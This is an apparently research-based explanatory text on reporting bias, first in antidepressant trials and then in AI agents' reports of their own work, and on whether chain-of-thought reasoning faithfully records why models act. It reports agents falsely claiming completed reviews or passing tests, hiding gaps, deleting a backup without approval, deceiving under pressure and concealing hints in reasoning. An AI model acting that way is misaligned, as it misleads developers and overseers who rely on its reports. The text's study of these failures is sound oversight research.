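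Turner and colleagues found 74 registered trials with 12,564 patients. They looked for an article on each trial and compared the article's main result with the FDA's decision.

| FDA's decision | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article conveys a positive result instead | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

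A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) apparently positive, whereas the FDA judged 51 percent of the registered trials positive.

The 22 missing articles are omissions, and the 11 conflicting ones involve both omission and framing. Each of those 11 covered a trial in which the drug showed no statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure the protocol had named as the main test. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two reported it but gave more prominence to a favorable result on another measure.

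Turner and colleagues also measured how much stronger the drugs appeared as a result, using a standard scale on which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. In the articles, it was 0.41. On these figures, selective publication of trials added 0.06 to the apparent effect, and selective reporting within the articles added another 0.04.

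Turner and colleagues could not tell whether trials went unpublished because companies had not submitted articles, journals had rejected them, or both. They may also have counted some trials as unpublished when the results appeared only in articles covering several trials. Each drug did beat the placebo when they pooled its trials, but the literature was misleading about how large the benefit was.

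Comparing the articles with the FDA's files revealed both the missing trials and the changed outcomes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74, counted ten negative trials that were published as positive because the articles omitted unfavorable outcomes or switched the primary outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. Five other articles on negative trials left the outcomes unchanged but concluded in their abstracts that the treatment worked. Readers could notice this mismatch by comparing the abstract with the results in the same article.

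The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found reporting bias in research on 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

There is also evidence that reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Articles reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47 percent) in line with the FDA's view, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The 11 percent is 4 of 37 trials, while the 2008 paper gives 3 of 36.) In the meantime, medical journals had begun to require public registration of trials, and a 2007 law had made it compulsory for many of them. Turner and colleagues consider it reasonable to credit these changes but note that lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped.

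### Facts and judgments in a fuller record

A fuller record can expose a framing that depends on a missing fact. If the auditor has the complete list of clean-ups, she can calculate the rates that A and B left out. She can learn from the agent's instructions that it needed approval, and from the other disk's records that the disk had room. She can also compare an article or report with a plan written beforehand to see whether someone changed the main measure. But the fuller record must be accurate and include the missing fact. The FDA's files, for instance, would not reveal a trial that a company had never registered.

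Which of the three rates best describes the agent depends on what the reader needs to know, so more facts would not settle it. A manager deciding whether to keep using the agent for routine clean-ups might reasonably look at the 20 percent, while an engineer who wants to know whether it obeys the backup rule under pressure should look at the 67 percent.

The cause of the lost orders is partly a matter of judgment for the same reason. Records could confirm that the deletion mattered by showing that the deleted backup was readable and contained the orders. But whether to blame the deletion or the database failure depends on what the firm had a right to expect of the agent and the database.

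People can still make such choices before they know which answer will look best. The firm could decide in February to report violations as a share of the clean-ups in which temporary files were insufficient. Turner and colleagues argue that fixing a method in advance limits false positives when researchers run several analyses, and stops them from presenting a hypothesis they formed afterwards as the one they set out to test. They don't claim that the methods that companies agreed on with the FDA were better than the alternatives.

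Emphasis is harder to fix in advance, and adding material can make it worse. The 2022 follow-up describes two negative trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that appeared together in one article. The abstract and the start of the results section highlighted a significant result obtained by pooling the trials and handling dropouts differently from the primary analysis. The nonsignificant results for each trial began on the fifth page of the results section. Although the article included them, Turner and colleagues decided that it had not reported the trials transparently.

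## How much do AI agents leave out when they report on their own work?

When an AI agent finishes a coding task, it usually gives the developer a short report on what it did. The agent chooses the report's facts, wording and emphasis. Researchers can identify omissions by comparing the report with the log of the agent's tool calls. The harness, not the model, writes this log, though the harness can also drop entries, as SWE-agent did.

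### Plans, logs and final messages

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made this comparison in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and contain 355,942 tool calls. For each session, the researchers looked for the plan the agent stated beforehand, the log of its tool calls, and its final message. They converted each of these into a sequence of actions, classified into six types such as reading, writing and executing (running a command or test).

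Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, change it and run the tests. It reads two files and changes two, but never runs the tests. Its final message is "I updated the settings file and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, write |
| Report | write, execute |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. The claim about the settings file matches one of the four logged actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 0.75.

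Recoverability measures how well someone could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model is given only the report and lists the types of action the report implies, which in this example are one write and one execute. The score, called F1, is twice the number of correct items divided by the total number of items in the list and the log, so a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Here, one of the two listed items is correct and the log has four items, so the score is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33.

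Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than the log. Write $R$, $P$ and $L$ for the sequences of the report, plan and log, and $\text{LCS}$ for the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing gaps. Then

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where $|R|$ is the number of steps in the report. Both of the report's steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculate divergence, the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order. It is $1 - \text{LCS}(P,L)/|P|$, or one third here.

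In the real sessions, the average report referred to 9.4 percent of the logged actions, and average recoverability was 0.20. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

Median repair was exactly zero across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But they tended to favor it more when the agent departed further from it. The regression coefficient was 0.771, meaning predicted repair was 0.771 higher when the agent abandoned its plan entirely than when it followed the plan exactly.

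Part of this relationship between divergence and repair follows from their definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be positive. Greater divergence raises the maximum possible repair. Both measures also use the same log, so both could increase if the six action types describe that log badly. High divergence does not guarantee positive repair, however, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports in the most divergent sessions typically did resemble the abandoned plan more than the log. The drift may well be real, but 0.771 reflects more than how agents write.

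### Why a short report is not a fault

The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions. An agent that truthfully writes "I read all ten configuration files" gets credit for one action. Recoverability has a similar limit, because a reader who correctly infers four of 59 actions scores 0.13. Both measures therefore largely reflect how short the reports are.

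A short report is a problem only if it gives the developer a false impression of the work, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give clear examples of misleading reports. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log showed only that it had inspected existing work.

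The two researchers also tried to measure how often the log supported a report's claims. They used a language model for much of this checking and tested it against their own coding of 99 claims. The model judged 67 percent of these claims supported, while the human coding found support for 36 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35.3 percent of claims lacked support. The model also helped match claims with actions for the omission measure, but its leniency there would make reports look more complete than they were.

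In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from randomly selected SWE-chat sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37 percent). One researcher compared each report with the records of the preceding work, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records justified, so some of these claims may have been true. For example, an agent that tests one case and reports that a feature works in every case has overstated its evidence, even if the feature does work.

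Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded the point. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69 percent overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent said it had fixed the code to ensure that a database's tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

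### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a test built around claims that are easy to check against a log, such as "I read all 240 files", rather than ones that can be hard to verify, such as "The fix works". It has five tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to review. Three involve code: a security audit, a check of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from a backlog of documents.

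Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Eight of the models were proprietary and ran in their makers' own coding software. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that these eight could take in all of each task's files at once. The researchers did not break any tools or press the agents to claim success, and the prompts asked each agent to describe the scope of its review.

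The software counted a file as "touched" by an agent if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the result of a tool call. Seeing the file's name was not enough. Files read by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs, counted too.

This standard is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol accessed all 240 proofs but received only 57 percent of their lines, and its statement that it had read all 240 did not count as a false claim.

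Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 percent). Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agents' reports on these incomplete reviews with lists of the untouched files. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 percent, it made no such claim but did not disclose that it had left files untouched. Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading. Together they account for 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews, which differs slightly from the sum of the two figures because of rounding. The table shows the totals and the results for five of the twelve models.

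| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of completeness | Gap not mentioned | Gap disclosed | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

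Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports and GPT-5.6-luna the highest. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap, while every misleading report from Claude Opus 5 contained a false claim.

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. The silent reports could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but a reader would naturally infer that it had read all the modules, and it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not show its text to the model. By contrast, in one of its proof reviews Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read only 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

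### Missed defects and delegated reading

An agent might skip files that don't matter. To test whether the gaps had consequences, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files and checked whether each report identified them.

| Type of review | Defect checks | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 342 (32.4%) |
| Falsely claimed completeness | 1,237 | 720 (58.2%) |
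| Did not mention the gap | 650 | 273 (42.0%) |
| Disclosed the gap | 478 | 367 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had accessed every file. Those that disclosed a gap missed even more, but their readers knew the review was incomplete and could look further.

Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and only 1.8 percent otherwise, so many of the misses happened because agents had not read the evidence. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and disclosures were more common in the proof review, whose defects were harder to find. The false claims did not cause the misses, but they give readers a reason not to check for them.

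Agents can get more files read by dividing them among subagents. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues had six Claude and GPT models perform all five tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. In half the runs, the agents had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in the other half they had to do everything themselves. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent.

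With delegation, the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because there were fewer gaps to misreport. The misleading share rose, mainly among the Claude models, where it went from 65 to 88 percent. Among the GPT models it rose from about 95 to 98 percent. A user who receives an incomplete review from a team of agents is therefore unlikely to learn that it is incomplete.

Delegation creates another opportunity for curation, because the main agent may know about a subagent's work only from the subagent's report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." The experiment did not establish whether this explains the higher share.

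OverclaimBench does not show how often agents mislead in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because agents did not reliably mislead when given simpler ones. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

Using a model as judge is another weakness. When Smyth and colleagues had the model judge each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them. This shows that its verdicts are consistent, but not that they are correct. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or merely failed to mention a gap, so the combined figure for both, 80.4 percent, is more stable than the separate figure for each.

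### False completion claims in other settings

Developers often complain about inaccurate reports from coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Of these episodes, 22.58 percent involved an agent misreporting the status of its work. This figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that the developer believed or silently worked around.

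Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share about inaccurate reports grew. Agents' coding may have improved faster than their reporting, but sessions in command-line tools, where misreporting accounted for more of the episodes, also became a larger part of the data. When Tang and colleagues analyzed command-line tools and code editors separately, the increase in misreporting's share was not statistically significant in either.

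Users also describe the problem in public. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing to handle a task as the user expected. Of these, 679 (10.3 percent) concerned an agent misreporting its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged although it had reported changing that file. People choose what to post, so this percentage does not measure how common the problem is. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated such misreporting as relatively serious and hard to notice.

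Customer-service agents also falsely claim to have completed tasks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 runs of a benchmark in which software checks the final state of a database. An agent might say that a customer's refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Advani found such claims in 45 percent of failed airline runs and 47 percent of failed retail runs. Most runs succeeded, so these cases made up about 6 percent of all runs.

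In the benchmark's telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3 percent of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. The check may have discouraged or corrected false claims, but Advani cautions that a single domain cannot establish the cause. In a second benchmark, agents recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs Advani examined. Those runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the count excludes agents that stopped without recording a result.

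AI companies now track false claims of success by their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. The evaluation organization METR also reports that models overclaim, and found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

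### What training might reward

The mistakes in agents' reports mostly favor the agent, whereas random mistakes would sometimes make its work look worse than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, provides a small example. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

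Agents may misreport their work because training rewards apparent success. Developers train models partly by having people or software grade their output and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that reads 60 files and claims to have read 100 may receive the same score as one that reads all 100, while an agent that admits to reading only 60 may score lower. Training would then encourage agents to make false claims rather than disclose what they skipped.

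Some evidence supports parts of this account. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. They also report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict how software tools would respond began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

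Another explanation applies even when the grader is hard to fool. Suppose that every training task was easy enough for the model to finish. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would always have occurred together, so training could not have rewarded one without the other. A model that had learned to aim for the claim would behave perfectly in training. The difference would appear only later, on a task so long or tedious that claiming to have done it was much easier than doing it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere.

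The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders were rewarding false claims, they could compare each report with the agent's log and penalize any mismatch. If agents always did what they claimed in training, there would be no mismatches to penalize, and developers would also need harder tasks that agents sometimes don't fully complete.

Smyth and colleagues offer both explanations for what they observed but tested neither. They did not train any models, and OverclaimBench cannot distinguish between the two. The SWE-chat sessions also don't show why reports drift towards abandoned plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favor coherent stories, or that models may use the plan as a template when they summarize, but they have no data that would settle the question.

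OpenAI tried to remedy the problems with o3 by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came later, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The problem persists in these models, but the training may still have helped, since there were no otherwise identical models without it for comparison. A model could also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it left a possible one unfinished.

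### Error, habit and deception

If an agent writes "All tests pass" without having run any tests, a reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether the agent made an error, followed a habit or deceived the user. The agent may have mistaken a search of the test files for a test run. It may have learned in training that reports on coding tasks usually end with this sentence. Or it may have written the sentence because misleading the user served some goal.

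Most of the measurements above are not designed to separate these possibilities. Smyth and colleagues count an overclaim whenever a report contradicts the agent's own tool records, whatever the reason. When an agent reports completing a task it failed, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, likewise treat the report as a mismatch with the log, and explicitly not as evidence of intent.

Error explains some cases well. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a flawed step. Some runs restated the step in its correct form, then approved the proof and stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version without checking the one it was given.

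Error is a less plausible explanation for a false report when the agent has clear evidence that it failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which agents could not open a file or complete a download. Most often they guessed or simulated an answer without telling the user. Xu and colleagues reused these tasks with three small open models and added a monitor that prompted the agent to review what it had done whenever warning signs appeared in the model's internal activity. This reduced false completion reports by 40.6 percent on average. Some agents could therefore report more accurately when prompted to consult evidence they already had, which is consistent with a careless habit but does not rule out deception.

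Researchers can test for deception by changing the consequences of an honest report. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral instructions with versions that add pressure, such as a warning that the agent will be penalized immediately if it admits the code is unchanged. Deceptive reports were more common under pressure in all three types of task. In one case, the agent understood the defect in the code but still overstated how much it had completed, which simple error cannot explain. However, an agent under such pressure may be obeying what it takes to be an instruction to report success, and OverclaimBench found misleading reports without this kind of pressure.

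Some other cases show clearer signs of deception, such as when OpenAI's agents faked tool calls during the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, but that incident doesn't explain why a different agent wrote that it had read 240 files. To explain an ordinary false report, an investigator would need evidence of what led the model to write it. The log shows only what the agent did, so the obvious place to look is the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately describe what led to the report.

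## Can an AI's written reasoning serve as a record of why it acted?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The model produces this text one word or part of a word at a time, using what it has already written as input for what comes next. The text looks like an ideal record of motives because it is written before the action, is usually in ordinary language, and often contains things the model leaves out of its report to the user.

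In the earlier example, an agent deleted a company's backup without asking and wrote in its reasoning about moving the backup to another disk. A seal could show an auditor that nobody changed those words afterwards, but it couldn't show that they describe what led to the deletion. Like the final message, the reasoning is an output of the model's internal computation and can be wrong.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

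Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), counts a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. A behavior is monitorable if a person or another model can use the text to detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline would, so monitorability depends partly on who is reading.

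An AI's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is not faithful to why the AI acted. Suppose an agent writes "to save time" whenever it skips an approval, although time has no effect on its choice. A monitor could still catch the skipped approvals by searching for that phrase.

Monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models 59 security analyses written by the model DeepSeek-14B. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It agreed with the human label 42 percent of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters inside a string would cause a program to write past the end of its memory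 buffer. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running. But monitorability can decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

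### Planting a hint

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, and each calls for a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove the text and check whether the answer suffers.
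- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that plant hints in questions. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favors a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, she infers that the hint caused the change and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

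Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six types of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

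Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. The other five caused 10,276 switches to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

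| Hint in the prompt | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
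| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its score in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed.

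The measured rate also depends on the classifier. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, it found acknowledgment in 97.3 percent of cases, compared with the judge's 53.9 percent. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The reasoning may therefore have mentioned the professor but presented the answer as independent analysis. Young compared the two classifiers with each other but not with human labels, so neither rate is firmly established. Some answers may also have switched by coincidence, since even an irrelevant change to a prompt can alter a model's answer.

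### What reaches the final answer

A second analysis of the same runs, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the final answer a user would see. It searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model gave the suggested wrong answer.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
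| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Someone who read only the final answers would have found no trace of the hint in 67 percent of these cases, compared with 12 percent for someone who also read the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore reveal influences that the model's self-report leaves out, so it is worth keeping even if it isn't fully faithful.

Final answers may mention the hint less often than reasoning texts largely because they are short. The prompt included an instruction to select one option, and in most of the cases with large gaps that Young read closely, the final answer was just a letter. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 final answers, but a one-letter answer has no room for any explanation.

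Other cases are harder to excuse. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option from the hinted one. Its final answer still gave the hinted option and justified it with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. In another run, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid stating that an option was false, which Young interprets as planned concealment.

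The keyword search could miss paraphrases in either text, and about 6.5 percent of the outputs reached a length limit, which may have cut off some acknowledgments. All the models were open-weight, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models such as Claude or Gemini.

### Does an unmentioned hint prove unfaithfulness?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful when it omits a hint in the prompt that influenced the answer. A model's computation is spread across many internal components, and any readable account of it has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete but still describe part of what led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful.

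They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three sets of questions, at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those texts with three dots and, if the answer changed, concluded that the reasoning had contributed to it. By this standard, reasoning that never mentioned the hint often still affected the answer. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the texts in many settings, and for 60 percent in one.

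Their next test asked whether the same model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of these switched to the hinted answer, and the reasoning in $c$ of those $n$ mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ random draws is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. This is the same calculation as for the auditor who drew five clean-ups from 20. If 4 of 20 reasoning texts mention the hint, a single draw finds a mention with probability 0.2, and five draws find at least one with probability 0.72.

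With the professor hint, this measure reached nearly 0.9 at 16 draws for one model, Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a model that could never report the hint would not start doing so with more draws. They also argue that if models were faithful only by chance, the measure would have risen similarly for every type of hint.

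The curves are weaker evidence than this suggests. By definition, faithful@$k$ can never fall as $k$ increases, and it rises quickly when the model occasionally mentions the hint. A model that reported the hint in one run out of five and rationalized in the other four would produce the same curve as one that always reasoned from the hint but wrote it down only one time in five. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish these possibilities in an individual case. An auditor also has only the text from the actual run, so a mention that might have appeared in another attempt does not help her.

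Their evidence from causal mediation is stronger. This method separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it. The model writes reasoning $c$ in response to $x$ and $c_h$ in response to $x_h$, and $p$ is the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

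$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint from the prompt but keeping the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there. Suppose the probability of answer B is 0.1 with the original question and reasoning. If it rises to 0.5 when only the reasoning changes, the indirect effect is 0.4. If it rises to 0.3 when only the hint is added, the direct effect is 0.2.

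With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Part of the hint's influence on the answer therefore passed through the text. But the direct effect, which bypasses the text, was often about as large, and it was generally the larger of the two when the answer was in the metadata.

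The software used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it caught 31 percent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava kept only the texts that contained none of the hint's words and repeated the tests that don't depend on multiple attempts or mediation, and their conclusions held.

These results show that written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but such reasoning may still leave out some causes. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which leads a model to write an argument for B, and the model then chooses B because of that argument. The text accurately shows why the model chose B, but not what prompted the argument. An auditor investigating why an agent deleted a backup may need to know both.

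### Tracing information from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) offers a framework that can accommodate both sides of this dispute. It treats a run as a prompt $P$, reasoning $C$ and an answer $A$. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer should pass through the reasoning. If the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning, the text is misleading. The paper derives three requirements from this.

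| Requirement | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer: $H(A \mid C)$ is low | The text is too vague to favor any option |
| Completeness | Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | A hint changes the answer but not the text |
| Necessity | Changing the reasoning would change the answer | The model has already settled on an answer from the prompt |

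A log is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind, whereas reasoning is complete if it states every influence on a particular answer. Reasoning can help cause an answer and still be incomplete in this sense. The mediation results show this because the indirect effect means that the hint influenced the answer through the text, and the direct effect means that some of its influence bypassed the text.

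Measuring these properties requires more than reading the text. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by testing how well a separate model predicts the answer from the reasoning alone. They estimate the other two by blocking the original model's access to the prompt or the reasoning while it produces the answer, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each.

One check of these measures used two models and questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The measures based on prediction and sensitivity ranked the models in the same order as these rates, but one that blocked access to the reasoning ranked them in reverse. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for an audit tool, especially because the check relied on whether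 the text acknowledged the hint.

### Summaries of the reasoning

Some AI companies show or store only a summary of a model's reasoning, so many auditors will never see the original. The reasoning may already omit something that influenced the model's action, and the summary then keeps only part of that reasoning.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed what providers showed of their models' reasoning in March 2026. OpenAI and Google returned summaries for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both in their apps and through their APIs. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned the raw text in both places. Anthropic showed app users a summary of Claude Opus 4's reasoning but gave developers the original. These arrangements vary by model and setting, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several display modes for Anthropic's reasoning text. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the harness received before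 interpreting it.

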